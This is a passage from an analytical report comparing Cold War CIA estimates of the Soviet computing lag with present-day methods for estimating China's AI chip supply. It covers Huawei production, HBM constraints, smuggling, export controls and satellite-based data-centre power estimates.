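| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years |

The CIA added that counting the volume and quality of production would put the Soviets at least several more years behind. For mainframes, it estimated this additional lag at about four years, which raises the total to 11 or 12 years.

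The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated the overall Soviet lag in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years in 1985, and attributed most of the change to Western equipment. If the lag fell from 11 years to 5 in a decade, the Soviets covered 16 years of Western progress in 10. A country that buys its machines ready-made could do this, but the Pentagon was arguing for tighter export controls, and a rapidly closing gap helped its case. The CIA gave the same figure for microprocessors, although the two offices may well have used the same evidence.

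The CIA could warn about Soviet theft of technology and still think the Soviets were unlikely to catch up, because stolen technology can improve a weapon without fixing the industry behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reported the CIA's view that Soviet acquisitions had become a significant threat to national security. Three years later the CIA subtitled its secret survey "Little Prospect for Catching Up".

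Outside experts were slightly more pessimistic about the Soviets. Seymour Goodman, an American professor and a leading scholar of Soviet computing, took part in a conference in November 1986 whose findings appear in the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987). The conference summary put Soviet information technology five to ten years behind, or more, and predicted a lag of five to ten years in 1995. These findings are a better check than the CIA's own later work, because the chart of computer lags in the agency's 1987 paper largely repeats the one from 1985.

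### Three lags for one chip

The date of a product's first delivery can hide a long struggle to make it in quantity. For example, Western and Japanese firms had samples of the 64K memory chip (about 65,000 bits) in about 1978, began selling it in about 1979 and were making tens of millions a year by 1982.

The CIA judged that the Soviets probably had the 64K chip in sample production by the early 1980s, say 1981. It gave no date for the start of series (regular) production. Its 1987 paper put the Soviets at least three to four years behind in series production generally, which implies a start in 1982 or 1983 at the earliest. The paper, which uses information up to August 1987, reports that they were still working to raise the chip's low yields.

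| Stage | West and Japan | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | about 1978 | about 1981 | about 3 years |
| First series run | about 1979 | 1982–83 at the earliest | at least 3–4 years |
| Reliable mass output | about 1982 | not by August 1987 | more than 5 years |

These dates are approximate, and moving the Soviet sample to 1982 would add a year to the first lag. Comparing different stages causes a bigger error. An analyst who compared the 1981 Soviet sample with Western mass production in 1982 would conclude that the Soviets were a year ahead.

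The relevant lag depends on what the chips are for. According to the CIA, the Soviets often put new chips into weapons while the chips were still in prototype production, whereas the Americans usually waited for full-scale production. A missile needs only a few chips, so the shortest lag may be the right one for judging a missile programme, but computerising an economy takes millions of reliable chips. The CIA roughly estimated that Soviet microprocessor output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the 60 million that non-communist firms shipped in 1983.

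### From factories to working chips

The CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974) estimated that the Soviets made 45 million single-piece chips in 1972, and another 40 million hybrid circuits, which combine separate components. The analysts added up estimates for individual plants, but they had almost no information on yield, which made total output hard to estimate.

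The analysts then compared their production estimate with demand. Soviet civilian users could have needed at most 8 million circuits, about a tenth of the estimate, and recent military electronics still contained transistors and even vacuum tubes. The analysts concluded that usable output was probably only a fraction of their estimate. They had also received a report, consistent with this conclusion, that workers had to strip three Ryad machines for parts to get one working. The civilian comparison is fairly convincing, but the military one is weaker because military demand was what the Soviets hid best.

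Even complete knowledge of a factory's equipment would not have been enough to estimate its output. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data on magnetised wire. The contract rated the factory at 120 million bits a year, or 180 million in its first eighteen months. According to the CIA's 1985 survey, it made fewer than 8 million in that time because Soviet base metals were poor, so an estimate based on the contract would have been more than twenty times too high.

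Floor space was also a misleading guide to output. The CIA's 1987 paper cites an estimate that the Soviet chip industry would have made over ten times as much in the same buildings with American processes and equipment. Finished computers were easier to count. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) gives about 800 Soviet machines for 1970, against about 16,000 American ones.

### What later became known

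Later evidence suggests that the CIA's first-delivery figures understated the Soviet lag. In 1994 Roald Sagdeev, a physicist who had advised Mikhail Gorbachev on science, wrote that the Soviets had trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years. Weiss, who quotes him, had an interest in showing a large gap because he had helped design the American export policy. The 15-year figure is also one man's round number for two industries, with no yields or production dates to support it.

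The CIA's own adjustments bring its estimates of the Soviet lag much closer to 15 years. For mainframes, the lag was 11 or 12 years after allowing for volume and quality, and the agency expected the Soviets to lose another one to three years by 1986, for a total of 12 to 15. For microprocessors and memory chips, the adjusted lag reaches 15 years only if "several more years" means six or more. The analysts had warned that first delivery dates understated the lag, but the chart at the front of the 1985 survey, which a busy official was likely to remember, used those dates.

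The CIA's forecasts had mixed results. In 1985 it expected the Soviets to start producing 256K memory chips in the late 1980s, and initial series production had begun by August 1987. It also thought the Soviets would probably build their first supercomputer within three years. Sagdeev named the lack of a Soviet-made supercomputer as the clearest sign of backwardness. Whether the CIA was wrong depends on whether the Elbrus-2, which it had expected to be the first Soviet supercomputer, counts as one. The conference's forecast for 1995 could not be tested because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

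Secrecy itself caused some of the delay. The CIA observed that Soviet institutes knew so little about one another's work that they often duplicated it. Even the industry's own engineers therefore could not see much of the progress that analysts were trying to estimate.

### How far the comparison with China goes

The distinction between a sample, a first run and mass output applies to any chip, including Chinese ones, as do the lessons about buildings and machines. Estimating a lag by subtracting the date of the American original from that of the copy is less useful for China, because a Chinese chip may not be copied from an American one. The minimum lag for a country that only copies, which the CIA put at more than three years for Soviet chips, also doesn't apply to a country that designs its own.

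The Soviet failure is weak evidence that China will fail. The biggest difference between the two is the market. The CIA blamed the Soviet lag partly on factories that answered to quotas and got little feedback from users. It also noted that American chipmakers credited their high yields largely to volume, since making huge numbers of chips quickly exposes the steps that ruin them. China's chipmakers have commercial customers and a vast electronics industry to supply, so they can learn in ways that Soviet factories could not. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology policy, argues that imported technology has its most lasting effects once the recipient makes advances of its own. The experts at the 1986 conference already saw a contrast, doubting that the Soviet Union would reform even as far as China had by then.

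China's place in world supply chains also gives outsiders more evidence. Its firms have bought much of their equipment openly, and analysts can buy many of its chips and take them apart. But the same trade makes it harder to tell what China can do alone. A processor from a Chinese company may contain foreign-made parts, and a count of finished processors could include some made with stockpiled imports that China cannot replace.

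## Supply accounts: how many AI chips China makes and holds

Analysts who want to know how many AI chips China has usually treat it as a bookkeeping problem. They add up the chips its factories made, the ones it imported legally and the ones smugglers brought in, then subtract those that no longer work:

chips held = domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips − retired chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) covers most of this calculation. The table gives its results in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges.

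| Term | Estimate | Range | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Huawei's production, and how well its chips perform |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China's share of early Nvidia sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Shipments that nobody caught |
| Retired chips | not counted | – | Failure rates in Chinese data centres |

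That makes about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. ChinaTalk adds about 1 million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, for a headline figure of 2.8 million. Some apparent disagreements between estimates come from whether they include these rented chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, says in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, while ChinaTalk gives China more than an eighth of the world's total. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's share falls to about 9%. Other counts leave out more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled chips, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) count only verified Chinese systems and call the result a lower bound.

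Legal imports are the easiest part of China's supply to estimate because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. The estimate is least certain for Nvidia's A100. Nvidia sold the same model everywhere until the US government restricted it in October 2022, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. Nvidia then designed weaker chips just for the Chinese market, and analysts can attribute those sales to China with more confidence. The best-selling of these was the H20, with about 1.5 million sold by April 2025.

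Those H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit measures peak calculating speed, and the H20 is slow by that measure. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models, which depends more on memory. The unit probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, as 77% of an H100. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from CFR, an American think tank that wants to keep the export controls, cites researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek who put it at 60%. Using their figure would cut the domestic total by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

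Leaving out retirements has caused little error so far. Even if every A100 and comparable AMD chip that China bought before October 2022 had failed, the total would fall by less than 4%. The omission will matter more towards the end of the decade, when today's much larger purchases wear out.

A companion ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much computing China would need to train and run its known models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing. Their agreement gives some support to the total, but with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, a match this close was partly luck. A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speech meant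 calculations with 16-bit numbers, or half as many if it meant 8-bit. The comment does not specify which, so the figure is of limited use as a check on the total.

### From wafers to finished chips

Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of ChinaTalk's domestic total. In principle an outsider could calculate their number from the factory's inputs. Epoch AI, in a September 2026 report on whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia, says that the 910C has two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, a common approximation is:

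dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The number of complete dies on a wafer is roughly the wafer's area divided by the die's area, minus the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, that is 106 minus 26, or about 80. Ten thousand wafers hold about 804,000 dies. Each 910C uses two, so that is enough for 121,000 finished 910Cs if 30% of the dies work, or 201,000 if 50% work.

The actual inputs are estimates of varying quality. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) gives a yield of about 30% for the 910C, which it took from another website's account of a report by the bank Mizuho. For wafers, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They work for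 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In their baseline, Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month. Over a year, that would give 2.9 million 910Cs at 30% yield and 4.8 million at 50%. (They also write that 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions" of dies a month, which must be a slip, since that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even if every one works.)

Outsiders know much more about SMIC's Taiwanese rival TSMC, which publishes its quarterly revenue for each generation of chip. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to estimate the number of wafers. Outsiders have no comparable revenue figure for SMIC's advanced production.

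An outdated die size can also throw the calculation off. Manufacturing defects are scattered over the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially as the area grows:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, assuming that 70% of the dies work. At the same defect density, about 18% of 665 mm² dies and about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work. This is probably why Huawei switched to two dies of about 400 mm² for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. A wafer holds 143 of the smaller dies instead of 80 of the larger ones, and a larger share of them work, so the number of working dies per wafer rises from about 14 to about 51. An analyst who knew SMIC's wafer count exactly but used the 2025 die size for the 2026 chip would underestimate the number of working dies by a factor of more than three.

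### Memory as the limit on output

Working dies are useless for a 910C without high-bandwidth memory. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and some packages fail when the factory puts the parts together. The full calculation is therefore:

finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8), × packaging yield

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80%. The table combines both numbers with the wafer figures above, then changes one input at a time.

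| Inputs for 2026 | Working pairs of dies | Sets of memory | Finished 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 wafers a month, 30% yield, 2 million stacks | 2.9 million | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Die yield of 50% | 4.8 million | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Half as many wafers | 1.4 million | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 2.9 million | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Twice as many stacks | 2.9 million | 500,000 | 400,000 |

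Here, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can finish, so a higher yield at SMIC would not raise its output. Raising the yield from 30% to 50% adds 1.9 million pairs of dies, but Huawei would not have the memory to use them. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 using only Chinese HBM.

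Epoch AI's estimate of China's memory supply depends heavily on timing. It uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafer production, but treats them as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of each year. It also allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Both adjustments are sensible, but nobody outside the companies can check them.

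Huawei relied on foreign parts in 2024 and 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through a shell company. Chinese firms also acquired about 13 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month after the United States announced its memory controls in December 2024 and before it began enforcing them.

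Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks of this memory left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and subtracts about 7.6 million for the chips Huawei had already made, allowing for packaging failures. Because the estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, it is sensitive to the assumed share. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks, enough would remain for only 150,000 chips.

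The stock of TSMC dies makes it hard to tell how many dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues' production figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei used about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of packages failed. The TSMC dies alone could have covered all of that, if most of them worked. Huawei could therefore have reached its total output in those years whether SMIC made many dies or very few. Patel and colleagues believe it made many, some of which were waiting for memory. Taking finished chips apart can show where their parts came from, but only for the samples someone can get.

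### Estimates of Huawei's output

Published estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips. The lowest comes from US Commerce Department testimony. Epoch AI's methodology for its chip sales data lists it alongside estimates from SemiAnalysis, the research firm Bernstein and Bloomberg. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays Bloomberg's report on Huawei's plans for 2026.

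| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, in Epoch AI | 200,000 | – | Perhaps only chips with Chinese-made parts |
| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | about 300,000 | about 600,000 | 910C only |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | 700,000 | – | Shipments of three Ascend models |
| Bernstein, in Epoch AI | 700,000 | – | 910B and 910C |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | For 2026, only 910Cs with Chinese HBM |
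| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | All Ascends, with any memory |

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, which would explain its low figure of 200,000. But CXMT made very little HBM in 2025, so such a count would probably have been far below 200,000. The figure would fit better if officials counted chips with SMIC processors and foreign memory, or if they thought SMIC's yield was poor. Patel and colleagues reject the figure as "significantly off the mark".

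The estimates near 800,000 are not independent, because Epoch AI followed SemiAnalysis on the number of 910Cs, whose work was more detailed than the bank estimates Epoch had seen in the press. Bernstein's total is 13% lower than SemiAnalysis's in chips but about 30% lower in computing power. Bernstein expected equal numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs, while SemiAnalysis expected four times as many 910Cs as 910Bs, and a 910C has more than twice the computing power of a 910B.

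For 2026, the gap between 300,000 and 1.5 million comes mostly from a change in Huawei's design. Patel and colleagues were writing in September 2025, and they dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei then brought out the Ascend 950PR, which appears to use a slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. It is meant for the stage in which a model reads a prompt, which depends less on memory speed. Epoch AI's 1.5 million consists of:

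- 750,000 950PRs, without HBM
- 430,000 910Cs, using stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 of another version, the 950DT, using Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs using HBM smuggled in 2026

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is close to the earlier SemiAnalysis forecast, though Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's data to calculate it. In Epoch AI's account, the forecast for the supply of Chinese HBM has held up, but the forecast that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 has not. A memory shortage limits how many chips of a particular design Huawei can make, and Huawei could change the design.

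Reports also mix up dies and chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, which is easy to mistake for Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips. At two dies per chip, that many chips would need 3 million dies. Either Huawei nearly doubled its plans in the following year or one of the figures is wrong.

Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which supports the higher number. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives a revenue figure that seems low for that many chips. If the 320,000 950DTs sell for $20,000 each, as Epoch AI assumes, they bring in $6.4 billion. That leaves $5.6 billion for the other 1.18 million chips, or about $4,750 each. By comparison, the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon got about $8,500 in 2025 for a chip with roughly a quarter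 of an H100's computing power. Huawei may keep many chips for its own data centres or sell them the following year. If it doesn't, the assumed price or the number of chips is probably too high.

Cambricon's chips are much easier to count because the company reports to shareholders. According to its annual report, it produced 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI calculates from this that it sold about 110,000 AI processors. Cambricon's plans are less reliable than its accounts, since a listed company risks little by announcing an ambitious target and may please investors by doing so. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that the company would have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and would also need HBM.

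Everyone who supplies these numbers has some interest in them. A low estimate of Huawei's output helps officials argue that export controls are working. Huawei wants customers to believe that it can deliver, and Nvidia wants to sell in China, so it benefits when Huawei looks like a strong competitor. Banks write for investors. SemiAnalysis calls for tighter controls on memory, and its low forecast for 2026 supported the argument that such controls work. Yet its figure for 2025 was four times the government's, so an estimator's politics do not reliably predict whether its number will be too high or too low.

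The disagreement hardly matters for comparing China with the United States. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what it expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, and even at the top of its uncertainty range the share is only 6%. The disagreement matters much more for judging what China could do with its own chips. An estimate of 300,000 also implies that the industry is shrinking, whereas 1.5 million implies that it nearly doubled its output in a year.

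### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from known cases and scale them up. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one might sell in a year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a version of that method and adds a separate estimate from the export side. It lists alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was sending them on to China, though the indictment states explicitly only that $510 million worth arrived.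 In the other, the Singapore firm Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Although at least 50,000 or so were missing from those sites, this does not show that they reached China.

Epoch AI estimates the total number of chips smuggled into China by discounting alleged cases that may be false, then dividing by the share of smuggling it thinks is detected. It puts this share at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the share, and it accounts for almost all of the range in the estimated total. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases did reach China, the total would be 188,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25% and 1.5 million at 10%.

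The grey-market estimate has a similar problem. American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and reporters spoke to a fraction of them. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, and one described an order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumes that each seller sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

| Estimate of smuggling through 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
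| Chips diverted abroad | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips resold in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined range starts higher than either of the others because Epoch AI ran thousands of random simulations of each and averaged the results, and an average is very low only when both estimates are low. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But the methods share some evidence, including several of the same smugglers, so the true uncertainty is probably wider, especially at the bottom. The range already spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will make in 2026.

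One new case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro charges became public, reflecting new information rather than new shipments. Estimates based on cases also depend on how hard governments look for smuggling, so a rise in prosecutions may reflect more enforcement as well as more smuggling.

Customs records offer a check on smuggling that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of price to computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling is a plausible explanation because selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers have little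 reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while exporters have a strong reason to hide them elsewhere. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains a restricted chip.

Few restricted chips appear by name in documents. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese university and research purchases, and 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. It says these figures almost certainly understate the trade. The records are good evidence that restricted chips reach China, including buyers with military ties, but they are too incomplete to estimate the total.

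### What export controls reveal and hide

Export controls create records, because a company that needs a licence has to tell the government what it is selling and to whom. Washington has also pressed other countries to keep records. In 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). But controls also push trade out of existing records. While the H20 was legal, Chinese demand for it appeared in Nvidia's accounts. Washington restricted it in April 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of other Nvidia chips into China over the next three months. Some demand thus moved from legal imports, the best-known part of China's supply, to smuggling, the least-known. Chinese firms also learned to order through intermediaries and to stockpile before a rule took effect, so a surge in purchases may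 reflect the timing of the next rule more than the number of chips China is using.

The Commerce Department's restrictions of November 2026 extend the paperwork to rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The department expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve this before going ahead.

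The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences too. Chip factories and packaging firms also need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips, unless the designer has approved or authorised status. This should make it harder to repeat Huawei's purchase from TSMC.

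If companies comply, the US government will learn much more about the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk could only guess at, but the public may not, because licence files are usually confidential. Rentals below the limit don't need a data-centre licence, and neither do commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers or social media users see. The recommender exemption depends on what a customer does with the chips, which is hard to verify from outside.

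Officials also have reasons to present the rule as a success. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman says the rule will help protect America's lead. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a department eager to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Megaspeed was part of that embarrassment. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

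China can still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says there has been a "paucity of orders". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. Chinese buyers may also be getting better chips illegally, or Beijing may be discouraging H200 purchases, as it did with the H20 after Washington allowed sales again. Import figures would look the same under all three explanations, though each implies a different number of chips in China.

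## Satellite images, heat and electricity

Analysts can use supply accounts to estimate how many AI chips a country has, but not where the chips are. Satellite images let them study individual sites. They estimate how much heat a site's cooling equipment can remove, work out how much electricity would produce that heat, and calculate how many chips that electricity could run. This works for large AI data centres because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

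### From an image to a number of chips

Analysts usually learn that a data centre exists before they find it in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the most detailed public account of how this is done, lists company announcements, news reports and social media posts among its starting points. For example, after the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of one county for recently cleared land. They recognised the buildings they found there because an Amazon site in Indiana looked the same.

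To tell a data centre from a warehouse, analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but its cables still come out of the building. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

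The analysts then classify the cooling units and estimate their capacity. Epoch AI fitted its model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit removes, based on the unit's type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

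The cooling capacity gives the IT power, meaning the power available to the computers themselves:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Total site power is higher still because it includes the power used for cooling. Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. The cooling overhead is between 1 and that multiplier, so the Omaha building has between 175 and 210 MW of IT power.

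The last step converts power to chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networks)

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying by Epoch AI's general overhead factor of 1.74 gives about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) of IT power per chip, and cooling adds a fifth, for a total of about 1.5 kW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts (MW), which is also 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate, 10,000 H100s need 15 MW and 500,000 need 750 MW.

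A 15 MW site would not stand out. An industry survey reported in Espresso's *38 MW Data Centers Surge in Texas* (2026), a weak source, puts the average American data centre at 38 MW. A single electric furnace at a steelworks can draw more than 38 MW. A 750 MW site would use about as much electricity as a large aluminium smelter, and only four of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* are bigger.

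These figures apply only to H100s, and newer chips do more with the same power. The table compares sites using data from that page and from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*. The last column adds 30% for cooling and other overheads, which is the average across Epoch AI's sites.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent | Total power for 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
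| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW | 1,360 MW |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 kW | 820 MW |
| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW | 770 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW | 550 MW |
| Google, Omaha (projected, 2028) | 395 MW | 904,000 | 0.44 kW | 280 MW |

The power needed per H100-equivalent varies almost fivefold between chips, so analysts need to know which chips a site has to estimate its computing capacity from its power. When nobody has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner probably bought in the previous quarter. That information comes from supply accounts, so an estimate based on satellite images is not a fully independent check on those accounts.

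Epoch AI says that true cooling capacity could in theory be twice or half what its model predicts. In practice, the model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values, and Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. The 77–118% range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference values, and it knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases.

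Misreading the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the power use at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because no building of that size could use so much power, but they might not have noticed an error of 50%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* criticises Epoch AI's published method for not explaining in detail how to analyse the images, which makes such judgements hard for others to repeat.

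In the United States, air-quality permits help analysts catch mistakes. Companies need these permits for diesel generators, and the applications often list the number of generators at a site and their power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Outside the United States, analysts often have no permits to consult.

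### Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's campus in Horinger is part of a Chinese government plan to move computing to regions with cheap land and energy. Builders began clearing land for the campus's three zones in October 2023. Only two of the zones later got the dense cooling that AI chips need.

Epoch AI treats coloured smears over a building's fans in satellite images as one sign that the building is running. The satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan looks smeared. On 5 March 2026, there was water vapour above the first building. The fourth had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane stood over it. By 12 May, the fourth building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. It must have started up between those dates, but the images do not show when.

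*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the Horinger campus's IT power for AI at up to 286 MW. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI compared this figure with those for the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The three figures are reasonably close, given that they come from different kinds of equipment.

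Epoch AI then reduces the estimate to account for empty racks, using a 76% occupancy rate reported for the whole district, not for Huawei's buildings. With three of the four densely cooled buildings running, that leaves 170 MW and about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. The same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack were full and 53,000 if half were. The images don't show how many racks are full. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the campus had the same chips as Colossus 2 would get 200,000.

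Official figures do not help much either. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that the district has 62 data-centre projects and 146,000 petaflops of AI computing. Epoch AI puts Huawei's campus alone at 160,000 petaflops for 8-bit calculations. The officials may have counted 16-bit calculations, which would halve Huawei's figure and leave it with about 55% of the district's total. Alternatively, their total may predate the building Huawei had running by August 2026.

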